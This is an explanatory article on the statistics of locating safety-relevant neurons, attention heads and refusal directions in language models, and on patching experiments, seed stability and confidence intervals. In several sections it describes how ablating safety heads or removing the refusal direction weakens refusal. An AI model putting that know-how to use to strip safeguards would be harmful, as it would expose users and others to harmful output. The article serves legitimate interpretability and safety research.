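# Stability of safety-relevant components across training runs, and the statistics of patching experiments

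## What is a safety-relevant component, and what does patching it measure?

Language models learn to decline harmful requests late in their development, when developers train them on examples of better and worse answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a network's behaviour by the workings of its parts, have tried to locate this behaviour inside the network. Several research groups now claim that a small share of a model's parts produces most of its safe behaviour. Their main evidence comes from activation patching, in which they overwrite the output of a part while the model is running and measure how the answers change. Each such experiment uses one model, one set of prompts and one way of picking out the parts, so it does not establish whether a second attempt would pick out the same parts. That depends on what the second attempt changes.

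### Neurons, heads and directions

A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer of the model adds to that vector. In Llama-2-7b, a Meta model that many of these studies use, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the model has 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens by taking a weighted average over them, and a block of 11,008 neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the stream. A direction is a vector in the same space as the residual stream. It isn't a separate part of the network, but researchers can measure how far the stream points along it and can add to that amount or remove it. Neurons, heads and directions all count as components here because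 an experimenter can intervene on each of them separately. A component is safety-relevant if changing its activation has a measured effect on whether the model refuses or avoids harmful output.

For neurons, the best-known claim comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, later retitled *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. They ran the same text through a model before and after safety training and ranked all neurons by how much their activations differed. They called the top 20,000, or 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2-7b, "safety neurons". One of the top-ranked is neuron 5293 in layer 28, whose fixed vector pushes the output towards words such as "sugar" and "mouth". This neuron has no apparent connection to safety, and its label rests entirely on the ranking and the patching experiments that followed.

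Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disabled the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-chat one at a time and identified head 26 in layer 2 as the most important for safety. They disabled a head by making its attention weights uniform, so that it averaged equally over the tokens so far. When they disabled the head that scored highest on a whole dataset, the share of harmful queries that the model answered rose by 0.63 on one query set and 0.58 on another.

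The refusal direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which subtracts the mean residual stream activation over harmless instructions from the mean over harmful ones. Doing this at every layer and at several token positions gives many candidate vectors. The paper selects the one that best suppresses refusal when removed and best induces it when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

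Engineers have begun to build tools that depend on such lists. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of 1,500 safety neurons to predict whether a model's answer will be harmful before the model writes anything. It was right 79.4% of the time on four benchmarks outside the training data. Zhao et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, fine-tuned models' safety neurons and report that the harm score of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model fell from 65.5 to 2.0. *SafeNeuron* (2026) describes neuron-level training that spreads safety over redundant representations, so that an attacker cannot remove it by pruning a few neurons. If the next model's safety behaviour depends on different neurons, a monitor carried over from the old model reads the wrong ones, and targeted fine-tuning adjusts weights that have little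 to do with refusal. The developer then has to find and validate a new list for every release.

### Patching, step by step

A linear probe, or any other correlational method, can show that a neuron is active when a model refuses. It cannot show that the refusal depends on the neuron. Patching addresses this by intervention. In the version that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe, it takes four steps:

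1. Source run: run the model on one prompt, for instance "The Louvre is in", and save the activation of the component under study.
2. Receiving run: run the model on a second prompt that differs in the respect of interest, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Replacement: run the second prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one. Everything later in the network recomputes from the changed value.
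4. Outcome: compare the output with that of the unpatched receiving run. If the model now leans towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark.

Safety studies often differ in where the patched-in activations come from. Chen and colleagues copied the activations of chosen neurons from a safety-trained model into a model without safety training, which then produced the next token. They appended that token to the text and repeated the procedure until the answer was complete. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a set of safe queries. Setting the activation to zero would be simpler, but it can cause damage unrelated to safety, because the rest of the network may never receive a zero there in normal operation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large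 Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) removes the refusal direction $r$, scaled to length one, from the residual stream $x$ by computing $x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Patching works in two directions. An experimenter can insert activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it. If the behaviour returns, the patched components are sufficient to restore it, given everything else in the network. The experimenter can also insert activations from a run without the behaviour into one that has it. If the behaviour disappears, the components were necessary for it.

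The effects of restoring a component and of breaking it are easy to confuse, but Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that they can differ. Suppose a refusal component C switches on only when A and B are both on. Restoring A alone doesn't bring the refusal back, because B is still off, but breaking A alone stops it. Now suppose C needs only one of them. Restoring A alone brings the refusal back, but breaking A alone has no effect because B keeps C on. A study that only restores or only breaks single components would miss A in one of these circuits.

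Real networks contain something like the second circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda point to work on backup heads, which become active when an experimenter disables another head. In one study, backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a breaking experiment would measure only the remaining 30%.

Chen and colleagues restored safe behaviour by patching neurons, while Zhou and colleagues broke it by intervening on attention heads. Neither result implies the other. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, patching 20,000 neurons moved the average harm score from −2.4 to −12.0 (lower is safer) in a Llama-2 model that had learned to follow instructions but had not undergone dedicated safety training. The safety-trained model scored −11.8. A restoring experiment on a large set needs a control, because patching enough neurons will always restore the behaviour eventually. Chen and colleagues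 patched as many random neurons in each layer as there were safety neurons, and found no effect.

### Outcome measures

Studies can measure a patch's effect on the output at a single token with the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of one answer minus that of another, for example "Sorry" minus "Sure". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for full restoration. If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch, the patch has restored (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5 of the behaviour.

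Probabilities are more familiar than logit differences but distort the size of effects. With only two possible tokens, a patch that moves the logit difference from 1 to −1 lowers the probability of refusal from 73% to 27%. The same shift of two units, from 6 to 4, lowers it only from 99.8% to 98.2%. When a safety-trained model refuses with near certainty, a component can therefore contribute a lot to the logit difference but barely change the probability. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) uses a probability measure, the gap between refusal tokens and all others at the first token of the answer. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model can lower the score of a favoured wrong answer and so look like a partial restoration.

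First-token measures take little compute, but whether an answer is harmful depends on the whole answer. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses according to a judge, which for Joad and colleagues is a trained classifier called WildGuard. Zhou and colleagues use the attack success rate, the share of harmful queries whose answers a judge flags as harmful. The two rates need not add up to one. When Zhou and colleagues disabled too many heads, the model produced nonsense, which their measure counts as a failed attack even though the model had not refused. Both rates reduce each answer to yes or no, so a component that weakens refusal without changing the judge's verdict appears to have no effect.

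A harm score records degrees of harm. Chen and colleagues used a cost model, a separate network trained to score how unsafe each answer is. Its scores had a correlation of −0.77 with ratings by GPT-4, where higher meant safer. The two measures therefore agree well in direction, though they may still differ on individual answers.

### The effect as a quantity to be estimated

Write $m(x_i)$ for the outcome measure on prompt $x_i$ and $C$ for the set of patched components. The patching effect on that prompt is

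$$\Delta_i(C) = m_{\text{patched}}(x_i) - m_{\text{unpatched}}(x_i).$$

In breaking experiments researchers often reverse the sign so that damage comes out positive; *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* takes the refusal probability in the clean run minus that in the patched run. Over $n$ prompts the average is

$$\bar\Delta(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i(C).$$

This average estimates $\delta(C)$, the mean effect over the whole population of prompts from which the researchers drew their sample. Another sample would give a somewhat different $\bar\Delta$. If a patch lowers the refusal probability by 0.55, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.70 on four harmful prompts, the average is 0.33, which is not close to any of the four effects. With a spread like this, the average depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the sample. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts in one of their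 experiments, and Chen and colleagues sampled 200 per benchmark. $\delta(C)$ also applies only to the population sampled, so researchers can't infer from an effect measured on plain harmful questions what the same patch would do on elaborate jailbreaks.

### What a repeat can change

The formula takes the model and the set $C$ as given, but both come from procedures that involve random choices. Researchers can therefore repeat a study in at least six ways.

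| What the repeat redraws | What usually stays fixed | What "stable" then means |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Data and training recipe | Networks with different random starting weights develop matching components |
| Fine-tuning seed | The pretrained model | Repeated safety training settles on the same components |
| Detector seed | The finished model and the prompts | The search procedure returns the same list |
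| Prompt sample | The model and the detector | The list or the effect does not hinge on the prompts drawn |
| Random control set | The selected components | The gap to random components is not a lucky draw |
| Sampled text or judge | The model, the components and the prompts | A fresh answer or another judge gives a similar score |

A result in one row is only weak evidence about the others. The safety-neuron study's overlap of more than 95% belongs to the second row, because all the models it compared were trained from the same pretrained model. Zhou and colleagues found many of the same safety heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna, another chat model, but these two models also share their pretraining.

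Some rows are empty for some methods. The detector, the procedure that picks the components, has a seed only if it involves randomness, such as a probe's random starting weights. The ranking by Chen and colleagues involves no randomness once the prompts are fixed, because their models always wrote the most probable next token. Zhou and colleagues also generated answers this way, for reproducibility, and then repeated the generation with tokens drawn at random from the most probable ones.

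### Comparing two lists

Suppose a detector ranks 100 neurons in each of two runs and keeps the top ten. The first run keeps neurons 1 to 10, and the second keeps 1 to 8, 41 and 77. The overlap is the share of one list that also appears in the other, 8/10 = 0.8. The Jaccard index is the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either, 8/12 = 0.67. For lists of equal size that partly overlap, the Jaccard index is $o/(2-o)$, where $o$ is the overlap, and is always lower than $o$. For example, an overlap of 0.95 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.90. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 100 neurons would share one neuron on average, an overlap of 0.1, and any observed overlap should be compared with that chance level.

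Neither number takes account of order. Spearman's rank correlation does. It compares the rank of each neuron in the two runs:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of neuron $i$ and $n$ is the number of neurons compared. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. If the second run ranks the eight shared neurons in the same order except that each neighbouring pair has changed places, every $d_i$ is 1 and $\rho$ is 0.90. If it ranks them in reverse, $\rho$ is −1 while the overlap is still 0.8.

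The choice of neurons to compare matters a great deal. If the second run's ranking differs from the first only in that the neurons in places 1 to 10 are swapped with those in places 11 to 20, the two top-ten lists share no neurons, but $\rho$ over all 100 neurons is still 0.988.

All of these measures rely on the assumption that neuron 5293 in one model corresponds to neuron 5293 in the other. This is reasonable for the models of Chen and colleagues, because their fine-tuning method only rescales activations and leaves each neuron's role unchanged. Two separately pretrained models have no common numbering, so anyone comparing them must first decide which neurons correspond.

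## Do repeated safety fine-tuning runs yield the same neurons?

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their models with five different seeds and found nearly the same safety neurons each time. The lists overlapped by more than 95%, compared with about 6% for lists drawn at random. This is good evidence that the neurons are stable when a small adapter is trained to rescale the neurons of a fixed pretrained network. The result is much weaker evidence about training that changes the weights, which is how developers usually make a model safe.

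### Training the models and ranking the neurons

Chen and colleagues trained three pretrained models, Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b, in two stages. They first produced an instruction-tuned version of each model by supervised fine-tuning on 110,046 conversations between people and chatbots. They then turned this into a safety-trained version with direct preference optimization (DPO), using 42,537 pairs of answers to make the less harmful answer in each pair more probable relative to the other.

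Neither stage changed the pretrained weights. Both used (IA)³, an adapter method that multiplies activations by learned factors, and Chen and colleagues applied it only to the neurons. The adapter learned one number for each of Llama-2-7b's 352,256 neurons, about 0.005% of the model's parameters. The resulting model was still fairly safe, with a harm score of −11.8 on Beavertails, a benchmark of harmful questions, compared with −13.97 for Meta's own chat version of Llama-2.

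To rank the neurons, the researchers sampled 200 prompts from the safety data and let the instruction-tuned model answer each in up to 256 tokens. They then ran both models over the same text and recorded about 40,000 pairs of activations per neuron. The change score of neuron $i$ is the root mean square of the differences,

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{safe}}(t) - a_i^{\text{instr}}(t)\right)^2},$$

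where $T$ is the number of generated tokens and $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$ in the safety-trained or the instruction-tuned model. Squaring stops increases and decreases from cancelling. A neuron whose activation rises by 0.2 on half the tokens and falls by 0.2 on the other half has an average change of zero but a change score of 0.2.

Few neurons change much. In Llama-2-7b, only 876 had a change score above 0.1, and the cut-off for the top 20,000 was about 0.035. (The paper gives the total number of neurons here as 341,248, which is one layer's worth of neurons fewer than 352,256. The selected neurons make up 5.9% of the smaller total and 5.7% of the larger.) The selected neurons are mostly in the deep layers of Llama-2 and Mistral, but in the first and last layers of Gemma.

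Chen and colleagues then tested the list by token-by-token patching, saving fresh activations from the safety-trained model at every step. Saving them once at the start wouldn't be enough, because the activations depend on the answer generated so far. The procedure takes a lot of compute, because each new token requires one run of each model. An answer of 128 tokens, the maximum in the evaluation, takes 256 model runs, so 200 answers take up to 51,200.

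### How much safety comes back

As the researchers patched more neurons in order of change score, the answers became gradually safer. They chose 20,000 neurons because patching about that many recovered "over 90%" of the safety performance in the instruction-tuned models. The effect shrank quickly when they patched blocks of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking. The patch did little damage to the models' general use of language. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by at most 0.1 in the instruction-tuned models.

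The figure of 90% depends on how one calculates it. On Beavertails, the instruction-tuned Gemma model scored −8.2 before patching and −12.6 after, and the safety-trained model scored −13.6. Dividing −12.6 by −13.6 gives 93%. But by the same calculation the unpatched model already has 60% of the safety performance, since −8.2 divided by −13.6 is 0.60. A better measure is the share of the gap between the two models that the patch closes:

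$$\frac{-12.6 - (-8.2)}{-13.6 - (-8.2)} = 0.81.$$

The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* repeats the figure of over 90% and extends it to "various red-teaming benchmarks", sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. An unsigned third-party summary of the paper gives the share of the gap closed for each model and benchmark. The table lists those figures beside the shares calculated from the harm scores in the 2024 version.

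| Instruction-tuned model | Version | Beavertails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2024 | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Llama-2-7b | 2025 | 101% | 101% | 76% | 73% |
| Mistral-7b | 2024 | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Mistral-7b | 2025 | 90% | 80% | 74% | 75% |
| Gemma-7b | 2024 | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |
| Gemma-7b | 2025 | 96% | 84% | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2025 | 83% | 81% | 68% | 83% |

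The average is 84% in the 2024 version and 83% in the 2025 version, and only three figures in each are above 90%. Patching about 5% of the neurons therefore typically restores around four fifths of the difference between the two models. Gemma's rise from 81% to 96% on Beavertails is too large to come from rounding, so the later version probably used new training runs or a different scoring set-up. The summary also lists two other methods of choosing neurons, Pruning and SN-Tune. Patching the neurons they selected mostly closed between −10% and 30% of the gap, so lists from different methods are not interchangeable under this test.

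A t-test comparing harm scores for the safety neurons and the layer-matched random neurons gave p-values from 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.67 × 10⁻¹⁸. This test does not measure whether another training run would select the same neurons. The summary of the NeurIPS version gives the same range, even though the patching results changed and Qwen2.5-3B was added, so the p-values are probably from the 2024 version.

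### Five seeds, and the overlap expected by chance

To test stability, Chen and colleagues repeated both training stages with five seeds and identified safety neurons anew each time. They report that the overlap and Spearman's rank correlation both exceeded 95%. The NeurIPS figures are the same, according to the summary. Chen and colleagues also repeated the patching experiment across the five trials and plotted mean harm scores with 95% confidence intervals, which reflect variation between training runs.

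The chance level for these lists follows from their size. Suppose two people each draw 20,000 of Llama-2-7b's 352,256 neurons at random. Each neuron on the first list has a probability of 20,000/352,256 of being on the second, so the expected number of shared neurons is

$$\frac{20{,}000^2}{352{,}256} \approx 1{,}136,$$

which is an overlap of 5.7%. The Jaccard index is 1,136 divided by the 38,864 neurons on either list, or 0.03. The number of shared neurons has a standard deviation of only about 32, so two random lists would almost never share more than 1,250. At 95% overlap the lists share 19,000 neurons, for a Jaccard index of 0.90. For lists of equal size, the chance overlap is simply the share of neurons selected, so it is 4.4% for Mistral and 2.9% for Gemma.

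This calculation treats all layers alike, although the safety neurons cluster in some of them. If all 20,000 were in the deeper half of Llama-2-7b, random lists from those layers would overlap by 11%. The overlap expected by chance is therefore somewhat above 5.7%, but far below 95%.

At 95% overlap, each list has 1,000 neurons that the other lacks. Many of them probably have change scores near the cut-off. About 19,000 of the selected neurons score between 0.035 and 0.1, and a slight difference between runs can push a neuron near the lower end off the list. If such neurons contribute little, losing them would hardly change the patching effect.

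The incomplete overlap could matter for tools that use a shorter list. The classifier that predicts harmful answers needs only 1,500 neurons, and the overlap of the 20,000 does not determine the overlap of the top 1,500. In the worst case, all 1,000 missing neurons would come from the top 1,500, and a monitor reused on the new model would read mostly neurons that are no longer among the 20,000. The high rank correlation makes this unlikely, but an engineer who wants to reuse the monitor still needs to know the overlap for the top 1,500.

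### What the five runs had in common

All five runs started from the same pretrained weights, and the adapter could only rescale what each neuron already computed, so every neuron kept the same role in all of them.

This design also guarantees that neurons can account for the safety training. The instruction-tuned and safety-trained models differ only in the learned factors, and training could not change the attention heads' weights, so patching all 352,256 neurons would turn one model into the other exactly. The experiment could still show how few neurons suffice and whether the seed affects which ones they are.

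The change score itself may add to the stability. Let $h_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ before the adapter rescales it, and let $\ell_i^{\text{instr}}$ and $\ell_i^{\text{safe}}$ be its learned factors in the two models. If $h_i$ is the same in both models, the change score becomes

$$S_i = \left|\ell_i^{\text{safe}} - \ell_i^{\text{instr}}\right| \times \text{RMS}(h_i),$$

where RMS is again the root mean square over tokens. This holds exactly in the first layer and approximately later on, because changes in earlier layers alter the input to later ones. The first factor depends on the fine-tuning seed, while the second comes mostly from pretraining and the text.

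Two neurons might have typical activations of 1.0 and 0.1. If training shifts their factors by 0.05 and 0.20 in one run, their change scores are 0.05 and 0.02. If the shifts are 0.10 and 0.15 in another run, the scores are 0.10 and 0.015. Only the first neuron exceeds the cut-off of 0.035 in either run, and it does so in both, even though training changed the second neuron's factor more each time. A list can thus be stable partly because some neurons are always more active than others. Researchers could check this by comparing the learned factors directly across seeds, or by ranking neurons on RMS($h_i$) alone and measuring how much of the safety list that ranking reproduces.

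There is some evidence that much of the overlap isn't specific to safety. Chen and colleagues also trained models with DPO on pairs of answers that differ in helpfulness instead of harmlessness, and ranked the neurons in the same way. About 15,000 neurons were on both the safety and helpfulness lists. If both lists had the usual 20,000 entries, they shared about 75% of their neurons.

| Lists compared in Llama-2-7b | Neurons shared | Overlap | Jaccard index |
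|---|---|---|---|
| Two random lists | about 1,136 | 5.7% | 0.03 |
| Safety training and helpfulness training | about 15,000 | 75% | 0.60 |
| Safety training with two different seeds | more than 19,000 | over 95% | over 0.90 |

Changing the seed alters the list of neurons less than changing the training objective does. But most of the gap between 5.7% and 95% disappears when the comparison is another round of preference training on the same network. Rank correlation distinguishes a change of seed from a change of objective even less well. The third-party summary of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* gives a correlation above 0.95 between safety and helpfulness neurons, the same bound as for two safety runs with different seeds. Correlations with neurons from reasoning and information-extraction training were much lower, so the ranking does depend on the training data.

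The shared neurons affect both safety and helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues copied these neurons' activations from the helpfulness-trained Llama-2 model into the safety-trained one, helpfulness rose by 9.3 points and the harm score worsened by 9.7. Copying in the other direction improved the harm score by 12.9 points and lowered helpfulness by 3.5. Safety training and helpfulness training in these models therefore differ largely in how active they make the shared neurons. A monitor that reads these activations could work well on one model and badly on another, even if nearly the same neurons were identified in both.

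The five runs also shared a ranking method and a source of prompts. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) varied the data instead. They applied four methods for finding safety-relevant parameters to models from four families, using ten identification datasets, and found only low to moderate overlap by the Jaccard index. Their parameters range from single weights to whole layers, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with those for neurons. But the contrast is large enough that the 95% figure can't be taken to show that searches for safety components generally agree.

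### Training that changes the weights

Chen and colleagues write that the effect of full fine-tuning on safety neurons "is unknown". Because full fine-tuning can change every weight, a neuron may begin to respond to different inputs or write a different vector, so the same index would no longer refer to the same function. Part of the safety training may also end up in attention heads, where a search over neurons would miss it. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of GPT-2 as one reason for optimism. In that study, DPO left the parameters of many toxicity-related neurons largely unchanged and mainly suppressed their activations. However, the study covered a much smaller model and only the reduction of toxic language.

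Answering this directly would require repeating safety training with all weights free to change, then applying the same ranking after each run. The nearest available comparison is *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), which trained models so that a chosen behaviour would depend on fewer connections, and repeated this with three seeds. It covers eight models and four behaviours, none of them related to safety. One behaviour is indirect object identification, in which a model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

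The training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the stored weights alone but adds a learned correction to the weight matrices. Unlike (IA)³, LoRA can change what a component responds to and what it writes. The components in this case are edges, each of which carries the output of one part of the network to a later part. GPT-2 has 2,041 of them in this description. The procedure runs in rounds:

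1. Rank the remaining edges by an estimate of how much closing each one would change the output.
2. Close the lowest-ranked 30%. A closed edge carries the activation from a corrupted prompt, one with a different correct answer.
3. Train the adapter until the reduced network reproduces the original model's output probabilities.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy stays within five percentage points of the full network and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise restore the previous state and try a smaller cut.

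In 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, the final circuits had fewer edges than those the best comparison method found in the unchanged models, by a factor of 8.1 on average. With the same search but no training, the circuits stayed larger in 29 of the 32. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning with LoRA and no pruning, a later search also returned circuits about half as large as before. A list of components made before such training can therefore be out of date afterwards.

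Circuits from different runs often differ in size, which makes the Jaccard index hard to interpret on its own. Containment, the share of the smaller circuit that also appears in the larger, helps separate a difference in size from a difference in content. Suppose one run keeps 30 edges and another keeps 51, with 28 in common. Containment is 28/30, or 0.93, but the Jaccard index is 28/53, or 0.53. The larger circuit contains nearly all of the smaller one, plus 23 other edges.

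Such differences in size can arise because pruning stops at a somewhat arbitrary point. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of edges in the 19 circuits small enough to allow it. Eleven had no smaller subset that still performed the task, but in the worst case pruning had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough. If another run had stopped at those 3, containment would be 1 and the Jaccard index 0.25.

The two measures can rank circuits in opposite orders. Earlier researchers had identified by hand a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2. The search in the unchanged model returned 61 heads, including 25 of those 26, while the condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of the 26.

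| Compared with the 26 published heads | Heads found | Heads in common | Containment | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in the unchanged model | 61 | 25 | 25/26 = 0.96 | 25/62 = 0.40 |
| Condensed circuit | 24 | 17 | 17/24 = 0.71 | 17/33 = 0.52 |

The larger circuit matches the published one better than the condensed circuit does by containment, but worse by the Jaccard index. A study that reports only containment can make a result look stable by returning long lists, since a set that includes most of the network contains almost any smaller set. The remedy is again to calculate the overlap expected by chance. Senthil Kumar found that circuits from the unchanged models contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, but only 8% of the edges in a random set of the same size. Chance therefore doesn't explain the agreement, which also means that condensation mostly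 kept connections that were already important before training.

The choice of heads mattered a great deal within each trained model. When Senthil Kumar replaced every selected head that feeds the final output with another from the same layer, median accuracy fell by 0.62, and 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than chance. But the adapter had learned to work with those heads, so the test does not show that a new run would select them again. The paper describes its repeats with the sentence "Three seeds test stability, not uniqueness".

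Runs that share a pretrained model and data also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Senthil Kumar made 96 training runs but counted the 32 combinations of model and behaviour as the independent observations, which gave a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the reduction in size. Counting all 96 runs would have given about 10⁻²⁹. Chen and colleagues' five runs also share a pretrained model and data, so they sample only the randomness of fine-tuning. A network pretrained from another seed might have developed different neurons for the adapter to rescale.

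## How is a confidence interval put on a patching effect?

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges would include the true value. For a patching effect, the hard part is deciding whether a repetition would redraw the training runs, the prompts, the sampled answers or several of these. An interval that accounts for variation in only one of them can be less than half as wide as it should be.

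### An interval over runs

Suppose researchers repeat safety training with $n$ seeds, patch the components they find in each run, and record the average harm score $x_j$ of run $j$. If the runs are independent and their scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ around the true mean $\mu$, then the average $\bar x$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$ around $\mu$. This is the standard error. Nobody knows $\sigma$, so researchers estimate it from the runs themselves:

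$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\bar x)^2}.$$

With few runs, $s$ can easily be much too small by chance. Student's t distribution allows for this. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, $(\bar x-\mu)/(s/\sqrt n)$ follows a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, and in 95% of repetitions it lies between $-t$ and $t$ for a value of $t$ that depends on $n$. Solving for $\mu$ gives the interval

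$$\bar x \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

As an invented example, five runs give harm scores of −11.5, −11.8, −12.0, −12.3 and −12.6 after patching. Their mean is −12.04. The squared deviations add up to 0.732, so the standard deviation $s$ is $\sqrt{0.732/4} = 0.43$ and the standard error is $0.43/\sqrt5 = 0.19$. For five runs, the 95% $t$ value is 2.776, which gives a half-width of 0.53 and an interval from −12.57 to −11.51.

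Intervals computed from five runs with 1.96, the value for the normal distribution, include the true mean only about 88% of the time. Many researchers would use 1.96 here and get a half-width of 0.37. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses it too, but for benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions, where the two values are nearly the same.

The confidence interval applies only to runs that the same procedure could have produced. For the five-trial intervals of Chen and colleagues, those are runs that fine-tune the same pretrained model with other seeds.

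### Runs that share their prompts

All five runs normally answer the same prompts. If those prompts happen to be easy, every run scores well and the scores still agree closely. The spread between runs therefore doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different sample of prompts.

To include it, write the harm score of run $s$ on prompt $p$ as

$$y_{sp} = \mu + A_s + B_p + C_{sp}.$$

Here $A_s$ is how far run $s$ is from the average run, $B_p$ is how far prompt $p$ is from the average prompt, and $C_{sp}$ is the interaction, which is large if a run does unusually well or badly on that particular prompt. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be their standard deviations. An average over $S$ runs and $P$ prompts contains $S$ independent values of $A$, $P$ of $B$ and $SP$ of $C$, so its variance is

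$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{a^2}{S} + \frac{b^2}{P} + \frac{c^2}{SP}.$$

Suppose $a = 0.4$, $b = 6$ and $c = 3$, with 5 runs and 200 prompts. The variance is 0.032 + 0.180 + 0.009 = 0.221, and the standard error is 0.47.

The spread between the five run averages alone gives a much smaller standard error, because each run average contains the same average of the $B_p$, which cancels in comparisons between runs. The remaining variance per run is $a^2 + c^2/P = 0.205$, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.205/5} = 0.20$. The t interval would have a half-width of about 0.56, but it needs one of about 0.9 to cover new prompts as well. More seeds would hardly help in this example, since even fifty runs would only reduce the full standard error to 0.43.

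An interval over prompts shows how far a number would move with other prompts, but not with other pretrained models, as Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They measured how often small language models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts without refusing, and correlated these rates between models. For models that shared their pretraining data but not their pretraining seed, the average correlation on the main dataset was 0.814, with an interval over prompts from 0.801 to 0.825. That average comes from only three pretrained models, whose three pairs had correlations ranging from 0.793 to 0.833.

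### Paired scores and prompt templates

The spread between prompts is usually smaller for a patching effect than for a harm score. Taking the difference between the patched and unpatched scores removes much of what makes a prompt hard in both conditions. In the notation of the first section, the variance of the effect on a prompt is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta_i) = \operatorname{Var}(m_{\text{patched}}) + \operatorname{Var}(m_{\text{unpatched}}) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(m_{\text{patched}}, m_{\text{unpatched}}).$$

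If the patched and unpatched scores each have a standard deviation of 6 across prompts and their correlation is 0.8, the patching effect has a standard deviation of 3.8. Its standard error over 200 prompts is 0.27. Treating them as unrelated samples would give 0.60, which is why the error bars of the two averages can overlap even when the patching effect is clear. Miller recommends the paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions.

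The number of prompts needed for a narrow confidence interval depends on how much the effect varies between prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) computed exact patching effects for the edges of GPT-2 small on individual prompts and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error for such an edge is 5% of its mean effect. A common gradient-based approximation to patching often had a standard deviation larger than the mean, so its standard error with 100 prompts would be more than 10% of the mean.

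These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Experimenters often write a few templates and fill each with different names or requests, so prompts from one template tend to have similar effects. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each template before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{templates}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{template}}(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)\Big)^2.$$

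Deviations in the same direction add up in the inner sum, while independent ones partly cancel. With $m$ prompts per template and a correlation of $r$ between prompts from the same template, the clustered standard error is about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)r}$ times the ordinary one. For 20 templates of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.92, which raises the standard error from 0.27 to 0.52. Miller found a factor of 3.05 on a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

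Jailbreak prompts can share a harmful request or an attack template. The set that Chang and colleagues used includes 1,212 prompts, each of which wraps one of 300 requests in one of 91 templates. Clustering only by template treats two prompts with the same request as independent if their templates differ.

### Sampled answers and judges

When researchers sample only one answer for each run and prompt, the interaction term also includes random variation from sampling and the judge's errors. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this noise in four unpatched chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. On average, 24.9%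 of prompts received more than one label, ranging from 18% to 28% across models.

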